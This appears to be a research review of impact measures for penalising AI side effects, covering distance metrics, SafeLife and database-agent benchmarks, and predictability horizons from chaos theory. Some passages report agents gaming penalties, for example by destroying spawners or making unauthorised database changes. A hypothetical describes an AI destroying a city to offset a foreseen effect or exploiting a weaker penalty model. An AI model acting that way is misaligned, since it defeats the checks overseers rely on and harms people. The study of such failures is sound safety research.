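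An example that Gibbs and Su take from the mathematician Richard Dudley matters more for safety. Suppose an action has one chance in n of moving the world by n steps, and otherwise changes nothing. Its total variation is 1/n, while its earth mover's distance is always 1. If n is a million, total variation gives the action a negligible score, but the earth mover's distance gives it the same score as a certain change of one step. Someone who worries mainly about catastrophes would probably prefer the earth mover's distance. However, if the distance between states is measured on a scale that levels off at 1, as in SafeLife, the score drops back to about one in a million.

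### Why Kullback–Leibler divergence can be infinite

The usual way to compare probability distributions in information theory is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P and Q give each cell w the probabilities P(w) and Q(w), then

D(P‖Q) = the sum over all cells of P(w) × ln(P(w)/Q(w))

KL divergence measures the average extra length needed to encode outcomes from a distribution P with a code designed for another distribution Q. Unlike total variation, it has no upper limit, and it adds up over independent variables. Shifting the probability of a binary variable from 50% to 51% contributes about 0.0002, so 10,000 such shifts add up to 2. A million add up to 200, while total variation for the same million shifts is close to its limit of 1.

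The divergence divides by Q(w), so it is infinite if any cell is possible under P but impossible under Q. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that this always happens with fully described worlds, where the two distributions never overlap, so even an AI that is turned on and does nothing gets an infinite penalty.

Sorting worlds into cells helps only if no cell's probability drops to zero. Suppose a train has a one-in-a-million chance of being late without the AI, and the AI makes sure it is on time. The total variation is 0.000001. With the baseline as P and the result of the action as Q, the divergence is infinite. If P and Q are swapped, it is about 0.000001. Destroying the dam, which had even odds of holding, scores 0.69 with P and Q swapped, but infinity in the original order, the same as the train.

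If every zero is replaced with a tiny probability to fix this, the size of that probability can decide which of two actions scores higher. Suppose one action rules out an outcome that had a 1% chance, and another changes the odds of a coin toss from 50–50 to 75–25. With the baseline as P, changing the coin's odds scores 0.14. Ruling out the rare outcome scores 0.08 if zero is replaced with one in a million and 0.22 if it is replaced with one in a trillion, so it can rank below or above the coin.

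Other divergences, such as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, are never infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, which can't be zero where either of them is positive. *Investigation of Alternative Measures for Mutual Information* (2022) reports that, with logarithms to base 2, it always lies between 0 and the total variation. But for fully described worlds, both measures equal 1 whatever the AI does.

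Armstrong and Levinstein mention another large family, bounded Bregman divergences, but leave open whether they would work. The simplest member is the sum of the squared gaps. It gives 0.002 for REPLACE and 0.0001 for BOOST, so it ranks them the same way as total variation. But splitting every cell into m equal parts divides this sum by m, so with millions of variables it would fall almost to zero, as the largest gap does.

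## Experiments on how the choice of measure changes results

Nothing in the corridor moves unless the AI moves it. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife to test learning agents in a world where patterns grow, collapse and regrow on their own. Newer tests apply similar measures to language models that work with email, calendars and databases. In both settings, changing the measure can change which agent looks safer.

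### How SafeLife scores an agent

SafeLife's benchmark levels are grids of 26 by 26 cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life, a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies, and every other cell stays as it is. The agent can move and create or destroy the cells next to it. In some levels it earns three points for each living cell it adds to a goal area, and in others it earns one point for each red cell it removes. There are often green patterns nearby that don't affect the reward but that a careless agent will destroy. Some levels also have spawners, which produce yellow cells at random.

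A disturbance can take many steps to spread or die out, so comparing the grid at a single moment would be misleading. When the agent has finished, Wainwright and Eckersley let the world run for another 1,000 steps and record how often each position holds a green cell. They do the same for a copy of the world in which the agent never acted. This gives two maps of average density, and they measure the side effect as the earth mover's distance between them, which is the least work needed to turn one map into the other. They can calculate this distance for every type of cell, but the safety score uses only the distance for green cells.

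The features in this design are the types of cell and their positions. The weight is 1 for green cells and 0 for all others, and the metric is the earth mover's distance, with a cost that levels off as cells move further. The resolution is single squares in space but very coarse in time, because the measure averages over 1,000 steps. For example, a "blinker" is a row of three cells that switches between horizontal and vertical at every step. If the agent delays it by one step, four squares differ at any given moment, but the averages are identical and the score is 0. In levels with spawners, the averaging still leaves some noise, and two worlds in which no agent acts differ by about 10% of the average number of random cells. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of steps, so reducing it to 1% would take about 100,000 steps.

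Scoring covers only green cells because yellow patterns regrow after a disturbance and green ones usually don't. However, Wainwright and Eckersley rule out training an agent with a penalty that singles out a colour, because the agent would learn to protect green cells rather than to avoid side effects in general. The agent therefore has to respect weights that its designers chose but aren't allowed to reveal to it.

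### A penalty on every changed cell

Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents with a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting value, not counting the goals and the agent itself. This is a Hamming distance with the starting state as the baseline. They tested each agent ten times on each of 100 levels. The table shows some of the results, with every score divided by its maximum possible value for the level.

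| Task | λ | Performance | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add cells, no spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | none present |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | none present |
| | 2 | 0.27 | 0.13 | none present |
| remove cells, no spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | none present |
| | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | none present |
| | 2 | 0.53 | 0.10 | none present |
| add cells, spawners | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
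| | 1 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| | 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| remove cells, spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In levels without spawners, the penalty works moderately well. A λ of 1 reduces green side effects by 30 to 40% and performance by only 8 to 13%. Nothing in these levels changes until the agent disturbs it, so counting all changed cells gives similar results to measuring damage to green ones.

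With spawners, cells change whatever the agent does. The agent receives large penalties soon after each level begins, and their apparent randomness drowns out the reward. It can also reduce the penalty by destroying the spawners, because then no new yellow cells appear and the grid stays closer to its starting state. This is why yellow side effects jump from 0.09 to 0.91 when λ is 0.5. (A score of about 0.1 is what an agent would get for leaving the yellow cells alone.)

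At that setting, the score for green cells fell from 0.28 to 0.23 with the penalty, which suggests that the agent became safer, but the score for yellow cells rose by 0.82, which suggests the opposite. In a weighted sum of the two, the penalised agent has the smaller impact only if green counts more than about 16 times as much as yellow (0.82/0.05). The benchmark gives yellow no weight. Each setting appears to rest on a single trained agent, so the small improvement on green could be luck, but the change on yellow is surely too large for that.

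In a third set of levels, the agent only has to reach an exit, either through fragile green patterns or through robust yellow ones. With no penalty, it reached the exit in 64% of attempts and had a green score of 0.62. With λ at 0.1, it reached the exit in 6.7% of attempts and had a green score of 0.65. With λ at 0.2, the figures were 3.4% and 0.75. The agent caused slightly more of the damage that the benchmark counts when it was penalized for every change to the grid.

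### Growth and destruction

Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021) examine the SafeLife score more closely in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*. They divide the earth mover's distance by the number of green cells that would have existed without the agent. In their example, an agent places a cell next to a stable pattern and destroys four of the level's seven green cells, which scores 4/7. Destroying every green cell in a level scores 1, however many there were.

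The measure counts an extra green cell as much as a missing one. If an agent leaves the original seven alone but causes eight more to grow, it scores 8/7, or 1.14, which is higher than the score of 1 for destroying all seven. Burden and colleagues comment that whether the growth or the destruction is worse depends on what the cells represent and on "personal moral philosophy". A measure that counted only losses would give the growth a score of 0.

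Whether a measure counts gains can also affect what an agent does. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with the vase on the conveyor belt. With an inaction baseline, agents penalized for both gains and losses put the rescued vase back. The penalty that counted only losses of reachable states, without discounting states that would be reached later, did not lead the agent to do this. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so the rescue incurred no penalty that the agent could offset by putting the vase back.

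Dividing by the number of green cells is another choice that can reverse a ranking. Destroying 4 of 7 cells scores 0.57, and destroying 10 of 70 scores 0.14. Without the division, the scores are 4 and 10. Dividing makes small and large levels comparable, but each cell then counts for less in a level with many green cells.

Burden and colleagues ran seven agents through 13,000 levels each. The agent with the lowest side-effect score (0.229) passed only 4.3% of the levels, while an agent that acted at random passed 9.7% and scored 0.688. The best performer passed 70.9% and had a side-effect score almost as low as the lowest, 0.243. This more capable type of agent caused the most side effects when it earned a middling share of the possible reward. A low side-effect score can therefore come from competence or from getting stuck, and a designer can't tell which from the score alone.

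### Preserving one random goal

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried to do without a hand-picked list of features. They penalised an agent for changing how well it could pursue some other goal, and generated that goal automatically. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent had seen into a single number, and the other goal was to make this number large. The penalty for taking action a in state s was

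λ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅)|

where Q estimates how much of the number the agent could collect in future, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step.

They compared the random-goal agent with an unpenalised agent and with one penalised for every changed cell, as in Wainwright and Eckersley's experiment. On the one task with spawners, the random-goal agent caused 39% of the unpenalised agent's side effects and earned 111% of its reward. The agent penalised for every changed cell wandered about and usually earned no reward.

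The results were less clear on the three tasks without spawners. The random-goal agent's side effects were 28% of the unpenalised agent's on one task, 63% on another and about three quarters on the third. The simple penalty protected green cells better than the random goal did on the last two tasks, but it earned less reward on all three. Turner and colleagues attribute its success to the strong correlation, in static levels, between the number of changed cells and damage to green ones.

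Turner and colleagues built the random-goal agent without specifying that green cells mattered. They suggest that wrecking patterns makes a wide range of goals harder to achieve, so protecting almost any one goal protects the others. This is good evidence that a designer doesn't always need to list the important features, at least where the important change is destruction. But they still chose the network's input, a shrunken image of the game screen with colours converted to brightness. When they replaced the network with a random weighted sum of the shrunken image's pixels, side effects fell by 48% on the task with spawners but only slightly on the others. They also expected more random goals to help, but using four or eight was worse than using one.

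The test also favoured this kind of penalty by giving crates a weight of zero. The random-goal agent received only a small penalty for pushing crates because it could push them back. The simple penalty gave its agent a large one, and Turner and colleagues think this is partly why that agent earned less. If the benchmark had scored the crates' final positions, the simple penalty might have looked better.

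### How much a wrong distance can cost

In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) study penalties whose total depends only on the agent's final impact. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions for the best policy to stay the same when the penalty is misspecified, for example because the designer chose the wrong distance, and they give bounds on the error when it doesn't. In their grid worlds, such penalties prevented side effects and still let agents complete their tasks.

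One simple way to build a penalty of this kind is to charge the agent at each step for the increase in its distance d from the baseline. Over T steps the charges add up to

[d(s₁) − d(s₀)] + [d(s₂) − d(s₁)] + … + [d(s_T) − d(s_{T−1})] = d(s_T) − d(s₀)

since everything in between cancels. An AI that carries a vase thirteen squares then pays the same whether it makes one move or thirteen. Griffin and colleagues build on results about reward shaping, a technique that relies on the same kind of cancellation.

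A basic error bound is also easy to derive. Let d be the right distance and d′ the one the designer uses, and suppose they never differ by more than ε for any available action. Then the AI's estimate U′ of an action's utility is never wrong by more than με. If A is the action the AI chooses and B is the one it should choose,

U(A) ≥ U′(A) − με ≥ U′(B) − με ≥ U(B) − 2με

so the mistake costs at most 2με. If B is better than every other action by more than 2με, the AI chooses it despite the error.

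This bound is useful when the designer's distance is roughly right. Suppose the AI in the corridor can only choose between NUDGE, CARRY and SHIFT, whose earth mover's distances are 4, 13 and 16. If d′ is never wrong by more than 1, the bound is 2μ. NUDGE is ahead by 9μ, so the AI chooses it. But if the designer uses the Hamming distance over squares, the scores are 8, 2 and 4, and ε is 12. The bound is then 24μ, which rules out none of the choices, since even the worst loses only 12μ. The AI chooses CARRY and loses 9μ. Bounds like this one therefore do little to help a designer choose between different metrics.

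### Databases before and after a task

Tests of language-model agents raise the same questions about databases. AppWorld, an early example, simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Venmo and Spotify, with about 370,000 rows of data in 101 tables. Its 750 tasks come with hand-written checks that the final database must pass, according to *ProST* (2025).

*Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (Liu and Lu, 2026) shows how much the number of matching replays depends on what is compared. Liu and Lu took 71 failed AppWorld runs and executed the recorded code again with the same declared settings. When a match required the same printed output, database changes and verdict, 42 replays matched. When they ignored the printed output, 66 matched, and when they compared only the verdict, 70 did. They couldn't determine the final state of the remaining replay. Most of the differences in output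 came from the expiry times of login tokens. Another four replays matched on the printed output and the verdict but had real differences in their database tables, including different password-reset codes. Either code could be valid, so a measure that compared every field could report an impact that no user would care about.

The database can also omit something that matters. In another case, Liu and Lu produced two replays with identical tables. In one, two login tokens happened to match, so logging out with one cancelled the other, and a later attempt to add a playlist failed. In the other, the tokens differed and the attempt succeeded. AppWorld records cancelled tokens outside the database, so comparing tables can't reveal this difference.

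*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) is a stricter test than the earlier τ-Bench. It gives agents 224 tasks in working copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, and compares snapshots of every table from before and after each task. An agent scores zero if it makes any change that the task didn't call for. According to Pysklo and colleagues, τ-Bench checks only the state that the task was meant to reach, so an agent could pass even if it also deleted an unrelated file.

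Even in this test, Pysklo and colleagues ignore fields such as the time of the last update, which varies between runs and would make correct runs fail. They also leave out notifications, analytics and caching, which they call "invisible to the agent and irrelevant for evaluation". Leaving these out is reasonable in a test of competence but a serious omission in an impact measure, since the notification may be the main thing other people notice when an agent cancels a meeting. The score also doesn't reflect how severe a change is, so an unwanted change to one message lowers the score as much as deleting every channel.

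Other recent tests make different choices:

| Test | What it compares | What it leaves out or adds |
|---|---|---|
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | the agent's successful changes with a list of authorised ones | leaves out reading, failed calls, calls with no effect and some bookkeeping |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) | the final database with a model answer, in 507 business cases | adds separate checks for requirements that the database can't show |
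| *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) | complete copies of the database from before and after | separates harmless failures from damage, even when the agent declared that it had refused |

The measures in *Task Success Is Not Enough* and *One Success Isn't Reliability* can disagree about duplicates. The first compares sets of changes, and a set contains each member only once, so by its definition a second reply to the same email adds nothing. The second treats duplicate records as side effects. This difference matters when a customer receives the same refund twice, because the duplicate costs the business money.

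In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, which of two models looks safer also depends on which changes are counted. Claude Opus 4.6 made unauthorised changes in 13.4% of its runs and GLM-5 in 11.9%, so GLM-5 looks safer. The order reverses if only changes visible outside the workspace count, with 5.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.0% for GLM-5. Each model had 201 runs, so the gaps are three runs and six runs, and either could be due to chance.

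Sometimes there is no change of state to measure. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examines MedAgentBench, a test with simulated health records. Requests to read data reach the records, but requests to write data receive only a format check and a success message. The designers documented this simplification, and the grader relies on the reported write. A before-and-after comparison of the records would give every action, even a prescription for the wrong patient, an impact of zero.

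### Whether a backup counts

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) show the clearest effect of a single feature in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database, what decides the damage?* They gave small language models tasks on nine kinds of database software and counted a trial as a loss only if protected data was gone and the software's own recovery tools couldn't restore it. Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, had no losses in 432 trials.

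Kaya and colleagues recorded losses in 392 trials, but in 215 of them the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table. One task had told the agent to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the list didn't mention the backup. The researchers had decided before the experiment that the copy was protected data, so losing it counted as damage. Afterwards, they recounted without it. With the copy included, MySQL had losses in 15% of trials and Valkey in about 13%. Counting only original rows, MySQL had losses in 7% of trials and Valkey in 11%.

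The recount also changes how effective a safeguard appears. Kaya and colleagues restricted the agents' permissions to the minimum each vendor recommends, or to their own equivalent where the vendor had no recommendation. By the original count, this reduced losses on six of eight systems. By the recount, it eliminated losses on two and made almost no difference on four, including PostgreSQL and MySQL. On those four, it mainly stopped agents from deleting the backup. This matters little to an operator who can easily make another copy, but it could be the most important result in the experiment for someone whose only copy is that backup.

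### Penalising harm to absent teams

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026), in *The Helpful Agent Problem*, tested a penalty on language models. Two agents work on separate tasks in one code repository. Each owns some files and has to ask a reviewer for changes to any others. When the reviewer stops responding, the agents often make changes for each other, although they aren't rewarded for it. These changes can break software that belongs to absent teams.

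The researchers run the absent teams' tests after each favour. If a test fails and undoing the favour makes it pass, they count the favour as harmful. The features are test results, and the baseline is the repository without the favour. In the "trap" tasks, the obvious change always breaks something, but a more careful change would satisfy the request without harm.

They ran 200 trap tasks with the model GPT-6 Luna under each of four conditions. The counts below follow from their percentages.

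| Condition | Favours | Harmful favours | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| no penalty | 155 | 68 | 43.9% |
| penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 24.1% |
| feedback listing the edited files after a failure | 165 | 42 | 25.5% |
| feedback identifying the code that caused the failure | 174 | 36 | 20.7% |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, but agents in that condition also received repeated feedback about the harm, so the lost points may not explain the whole reduction. With feedback that identified the faulty code, a smaller share of favours were harmful than under the penalty, but the total number of harmful favours was slightly higher because agents did more favours. This feedback is therefore better by share, while the penalty is better by number of broken services, though a difference of two favours is too small to settle the second comparison. The feedback was clearly more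 useful, since 83.5% of the agents who needed help completed their tasks, compared with 70.5% under the penalty.

Some of the favours the penalty prevented were harmless. In one task, an agent without the penalty made one program's logs be kept for longer and didn't change the setting for anyone else. With the penalty, the agent approved of the same change but didn't make it, and its colleague kept asking a reviewer who never replied.

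In other tasks the penalty led to better solutions. In one, a program needed to handle pages of 1,000 entries, but the limit it shared with other programs was 100. An unpenalised agent raised the limit for all of them. Under the penalty, the agent added a separate limit for that program. A measure that counted changed lines of code would probably rate the second solution as having more impact, because it adds a new setting and makes the program read it, while the harmful solution changes one number.

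## Predictability horizons as a natural scale

Every measure so far has needed someone to decide which differences are too small or too remote to count. Physics may offer a way to avoid that decision. Many systems are chaotic, meaning that small disturbances grow until nobody can foresee their results. An impact measure could count only the differences the AI can foresee, and the growth of errors would then determine how finely and how far ahead to look.

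The reason Naiff and Goel give for wanting this is that people who talk about avoiding side effects usually mean ones that someone could to some extent have predicted. Lifting a finger now changes the air, which could eventually alter the weather and delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born, but no one could have predicted that.

### Actual differences and foreseen differences

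Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter chooses Alice over Bob partly because breakfast was apricots rather than biscuits, and Alice wins as a result. The breakfast had a large effect, but Armstrong and Levinstein argue that it should not count as high impact, because many minor events could have swung an election that close. They suggest looking at what one could have predicted beforehand.

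Suppose a million other people vote, each equally likely to choose Alice or Bob, and eating apricots for breakfast makes a voter who would certainly have chosen Bob certain to choose Alice. The breakfast changes the winner only if the others tie. The probability of a tie among n such voters is about √(2/(πn)), which is 0.0008 for a million. The breakfast therefore raises Alice's chance of winning by 0.0008, which is also the total variation distance between the forecasts of the winner with and without the apricots.

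A hurricane shows the same distinction more clearly. Suppose a hurricane will strike one of ten coasts, all equally likely, and the AI's action disturbs the air enough that the coast is in effect drawn again at random. We could score the action by comparing the world that results with the world that would have resulted without it, then averaging over the possible outcomes. The hurricane strikes a different coast with probability 0.9, and when it does, the fate of two coasts changes, the one now struck and the one now spared. The expected number of coasts whose fate changes is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. We could instead compare the forecasts with and without the action. Each coast has a 10% chance of being struck in both, so the difference is 0.

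In his 2012 post on reduced impact, Armstrong proposes that the AI should compare forecasts, estimating each cell's probability with and without its action before subtracting. If it instead estimated the size of the difference directly, it would get a large number whenever it suspected that it had moved a hurricane, even if it had no idea where.

Comparing forecasts seems the right choice. Suppose another action steers the hurricane to the tenth coast with certainty. The expected number of coasts with a different outcome is again 1.8, because nine times in ten the hurricane would have hit another coast. But the total variation between the forecasts is now 0.9. Averaging the actual differences gives aiming a hurricane and stirring the air the same score, while comparing forecasts gives them different scores.

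### The horizon formula

In a chaotic system, a small error in the starting data grows roughly exponentially. If the error is δ₀ at the start, then after a time t it is about

δ(t) = δ₀ e^(λt)

where λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which errors grow. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which an error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7. A forecast stops being useful when its error reaches some tolerance Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the predictability horizon:

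T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A forecaster whose initial error is a thousandth of the tolerance can predict about 20 days ahead, since a thousandfold growth takes about ten doublings. Measuring the starting state a million times more precisely adds only about twenty doublings, or 40 days, because the horizon grows with the logarithm of the precision.

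The AI's own disturbances grow in the same way. Suppose its cooling fan warms the air outside by a thousandth of a degree, and the forecaster knows the temperature of that air to within a tenth of a degree. The fan's effect and the forecast error grow at the same rate, so the effect stays at a hundredth of the error. If the forecasts with and without the fan are bell curves, the total variation between them is about 0.004 for as long as the formula holds, and it falls towards zero once both forecasts have spread out over all the usual weather. The forecaster's uncertainty serves as the resolution, so nobody has to choose bins, and the horizon sets how far ahead to look.

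### Lorenz's finite limit

*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula holds only while both δ₀ and Δ are extremely small, so it doesn't show that good enough data could extend any forecast. For a wind of 10 metres per second with eddies a kilometre across, the paper estimates that the fastest-growing errors increase by a factor of e about every three thousandths of a second. Extending the forecast by 100 seconds would then require dividing the initial error by a number with over 13,700 digits, and the random motion of molecules would swamp the error long before it became that small.

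Larger errors grow at a rate that depends on their size. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) notes that high and low pressure systems thousands of kilometres across last for days, while clouds change within minutes to hours. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz used this difference in timescales in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969) to argue that each scale of motion may have a finite range of predictability, however good the data.

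The argument follows an error as it climbs from small eddies to large ones. An error in the smallest eddies spoils the forecast for eddies twice their size in roughly the time that those eddies take to turn over, then spreads to eddies twice as large again. In ordinary turbulence, halving an eddy's size multiplies its turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. If the last step, up to the largest eddies, takes a time τ, then the whole climb takes

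T = τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = τ/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ

even if the error begins in eddies of no size at all. *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect* gives this series and draws the consequence that beyond the limit nobody could forecast even which way a large circulation will turn. With τ at five days, for example, the limit is 13.5 days. Instruments that resolved eddies down to about a thousandth of the largest size would already give 13.4 days, and perfect knowledge of everything smaller would add about three hours.

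Lorenz's argument requires that the energy of the flow not fall off too rapidly towards small scales. If it does, small eddies turn over no faster than large ones, the terms of the series stop shrinking, and better data can extend the forecast. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to the 1969 model is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with an energy spectrum typical of a different kind of turbulence. So the argument shows how a finite limit can arise, but a designer could not use it to find the atmosphere's actual limit.

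### Estimates for the weather

With the constants Lorenz chose, the horizon is about an hour for motions the size of a cumulus cloud, a few days for weather systems and a few weeks for the largest scales. Other early estimates for the atmosphere as a whole were 7 and 10 days. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the familiar two-week limit to a 1966 report of errors doubling every five days in an early computer model. It also reviews newer estimates and adds its own.

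| Basis of the estimate | Horizon |
|---|---|
| mid-latitude forecasts, with a tenth of today's initial error | about 15 days |
| simulations detailed enough to include storms, mid-latitudes | 17 days |
| the same simulations, tropics | over 20 days |
| averages of many forecasts with slightly different starting data | about 23 days |
| GraphCast with adjusted starting data, correlation with the real weather above 0.6 | 27.5 days |
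| GraphCast with adjusted starting data, still distinguishable from the unadjusted forecast | 33 days |

Vonich and Hakim took 732 starting times in 2020 and adjusted the starting data for GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model, until its forecasts matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average than the originals, and all 732 had improved. The two longest figures in the table come from 61 of the forecasts, which they fitted to 32 days of weather.

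These results show that GraphCast can follow the real weather for a month from some starting data, but not that anyone could find such data in advance, as Vonich and Hakim acknowledge. Some of the adjustments to the starting data also correct faults in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted data to another model, Pangu-Weather, its error after four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. An AI deciding what to do today has no access to next month's weather, so its horizon is shorter.

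Small disturbances also grow differently in machine-learning models than in older models. Vonich and Hakim cite a 2023 experiment by Selz and Craig in which Pangu-Weather's errors doubled about once a day, without the very rapid early growth that Lorenz's argument requires. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that errors spread to larger scales, but that the models reproduced the fast initial growth of tiny errors poorly.

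Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues attribute this to coarse training data in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026). Pangu-Weather consists of separate networks that step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour network's forecasts stay useful for 9.3 days. The 1-hour network, whose training data included faster changes, shows something closer to the butterfly effect, but its forecasts stay useful for only 2.0 days. To isolate the cause, the researchers trained 12 networks of identical design on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. The network trained on the coarsest data predicted the slow variables about seven times more accurately than the one trained on the complete data, and errors in its slow variables grew about an eighth as fast as in the simplified system itself.

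This is awkward for the proposal, which was supposed to obtain the resolution from the horizon. In these experiments, the resolution of the training data largely determines the horizon. It also means that an accurate forecaster can be a poor judge of its own impact. In physics-based weather models, the smallest disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two. An AI that relied on a coarsely trained model would calculate that its fan barely disturbs the weather, while the same AI with a physics-based model would calculate a much larger disturbance. (Hassanzadeh and colleagues caution that disagreeing with a physics-based model doesn't in itself make a machine-learning model wrong.)

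### Estimates for the Solar System

Planets are chaotic too, but far more slowly. *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012) gives a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years for the inner planets, and says that precise tables of planetary motion are possible for a few tens of millions of years but practically impossible beyond 100 million. The horizon formula gives a similar answer. If Earth's position is uncertain by one metre, and the tolerance is Earth's distance from the Sun (about 150 billion metres), then

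T = 5 × ln(1.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 130 million years

The Lyapunov time is uncertain. In simulations covering 5 billion years, *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) found a distribution of values that peaks at 3.7 million years and averages 4.3 million. The peak value would shorten the horizon to about 95 million years. For Pluto, *The Long-Term Dynamical Evolution of Planetary Systems* (2013) reports a Lyapunov time of 20 million years.

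Some forecasts remain possible far beyond these horizons. Astronomers can predict that Mercury will probably still be in orbit 5 billion years from now, although they cannot predict its position. *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System* (2023) puts the chance that Mercury's orbit becomes stretched enough to cause a catastrophe, such as a collision between planets, at about 1% over that period. Hoang, Mogavero and Laskar (2022) observe in *Long-term instability of the inner Solar System* that this period is a thousand times the Lyapunov time.

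An impact measure therefore still needs to include changes after the horizon. If an AI's action raised Mercury's risk from 1% to 2%, the forecasts with and without that action would differ by at least 0.01 for billions of years after every planet's position had become unpredictable. Nobody can forecast the temperature on a given day next year, but an AI that dimmed the Sun would make almost every day next year predictably colder. Comparing forecasts detects both changes, whereas ignoring everything after T would miss them.

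### Quantity, tolerance and metric

Chaos does not replace the designer's choices, because a single system can have many predictability horizons. Designers still need a list of features before they can ask about horizons. Lorenz's figures for the atmosphere range from an hour to weeks. *Predictability* notes that errors can grow very fast at small scales while large scales stay predictable for a long time. *Predictability of Global AI Weather Models* (2024) reports that the two-week limit traditionally applies to one quantity, the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, and that accuracy decays at different rates for different variables, weather patterns and ways of scoring.

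They also need a tolerance. The last two rows of the table above describe the same forecasts of the same quantity, but the horizon is 27.5 or 33 days depending on how much error one accepts. If errors double every two days, accepting ten times as much error extends the horizon by nearly a week.

The horizon may also depend on the metric. The Lyapunov exponent is a good candidate for a natural quantity because it is the same however one measures the size of an error, but this holds only for infinitesimal errors. Valadão and colleagues point out that the growth rate of errors of ordinary size may depend on how one measures them, and these are the only errors that matter for the weather. A horizon calculated with the L1 distance may therefore differ from one calculated with the maximum, so we can't use chaos to choose between these metrics.

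### Better forecasters calculate more impact

Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that an AI's limitations make their approach easier. If the AI has trouble predicting an event, its two probabilities for that event are likely to be closer together, which helps separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. Conversely, Lindner and colleagues object that an AI with a powerful model of physics will foresee more consequences of everything it does and so receive larger penalties.

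Learning more before acting can never reduce the expected total variation. A cell's probability before the AI looks at a piece of evidence is the average of its probabilities after looking. The gap between two averages is at most the average of the gaps, and since this holds for every cell, it holds for their sum. In the hurricane example, an AI that knows nothing about the draws scores 0. An AI that can predict both draws scores 1 whenever they differ, for an average of 0.9, which is half of the 1.8 that comparing forecasts was supposed to avoid. The fan's score rises from 0.004 to almost 1 if the AI knows the air temperature to within a ten-thousandth of a degree instead of a tenth.

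This may be the right result. With full knowledge, the breakfast still scores 0.0008 on average, but it scores 1 on the one day when the other votes will tie. An AI that knows about the tie chooses the winner by choosing the fruit, and many people would want a measure to count that.

Such an AI can hardly avoid large effects. Lindner and colleagues argue that if the world is highly sensitive to typical actions, such as moving about, which serve a wide range of tasks, the penalty applies to nearly everything the AI does. The AI then does nothing unless μ is small, and a small μ may also permit the harmful side effects. Sensitivity to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, is less of a problem because the AI seldom needs them. The AI might also try to cancel the effects it foresees. Suppose it can tell that its answer to a question will make someone sneeze, and that the sneeze will prevent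 a hurricane that would have destroyed a city. It could then reduce its penalty by destroying the city itself.

Making the AI worse at forecasting is a poor remedy because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, it needs to predict side effects to avoid them. Designers could instead keep the AI's foresight but calculate the penalty with a fixed, weaker model, such as an ordinary weather forecast. But the AI could then exploit the gap between its own predictions and the weaker model's. If it foresaw a tied vote that the weaker model did not predict, it could elect Alice with a breakfast for a penalty of 0.0008, and it could steer hurricanes by sneezing with almost no penalty.

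Armstrong and Levinstein also propose a measure that uses an ideal forecaster. They argue that if no record remains of whether some inhabitant of nineteenth-century London ever existed, that person very likely had little impact. For an AI, one could take all the data in a slice of the world 50 years later and measure what share an ideal reasoner would need, on average, to change its odds that the AI had been turned on by a factor of ten. A smaller share means a greater impact. They measure how much data the reasoner needs, rather than whether it could detect the AI, because they admit that with all the data it might always do so, however little the AI did. The idea resembles counting only information that survives at a distance, though they call the factor of ten somewhat arbitrary.

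### Coarse features can be chaotic

Lindner and colleagues argue that recording only broad features doesn't avoid these problems, because the world is still just as sensitive to small disturbances, and their effects can show up in broad features too. They point out that a small disturbance can change whether it rains in a city on a given day a month later, even though that is a very coarse fact. The winner of an election is coarser still, with only two possible values, but in a tie it depends on details as small as what one person ate for breakfast.

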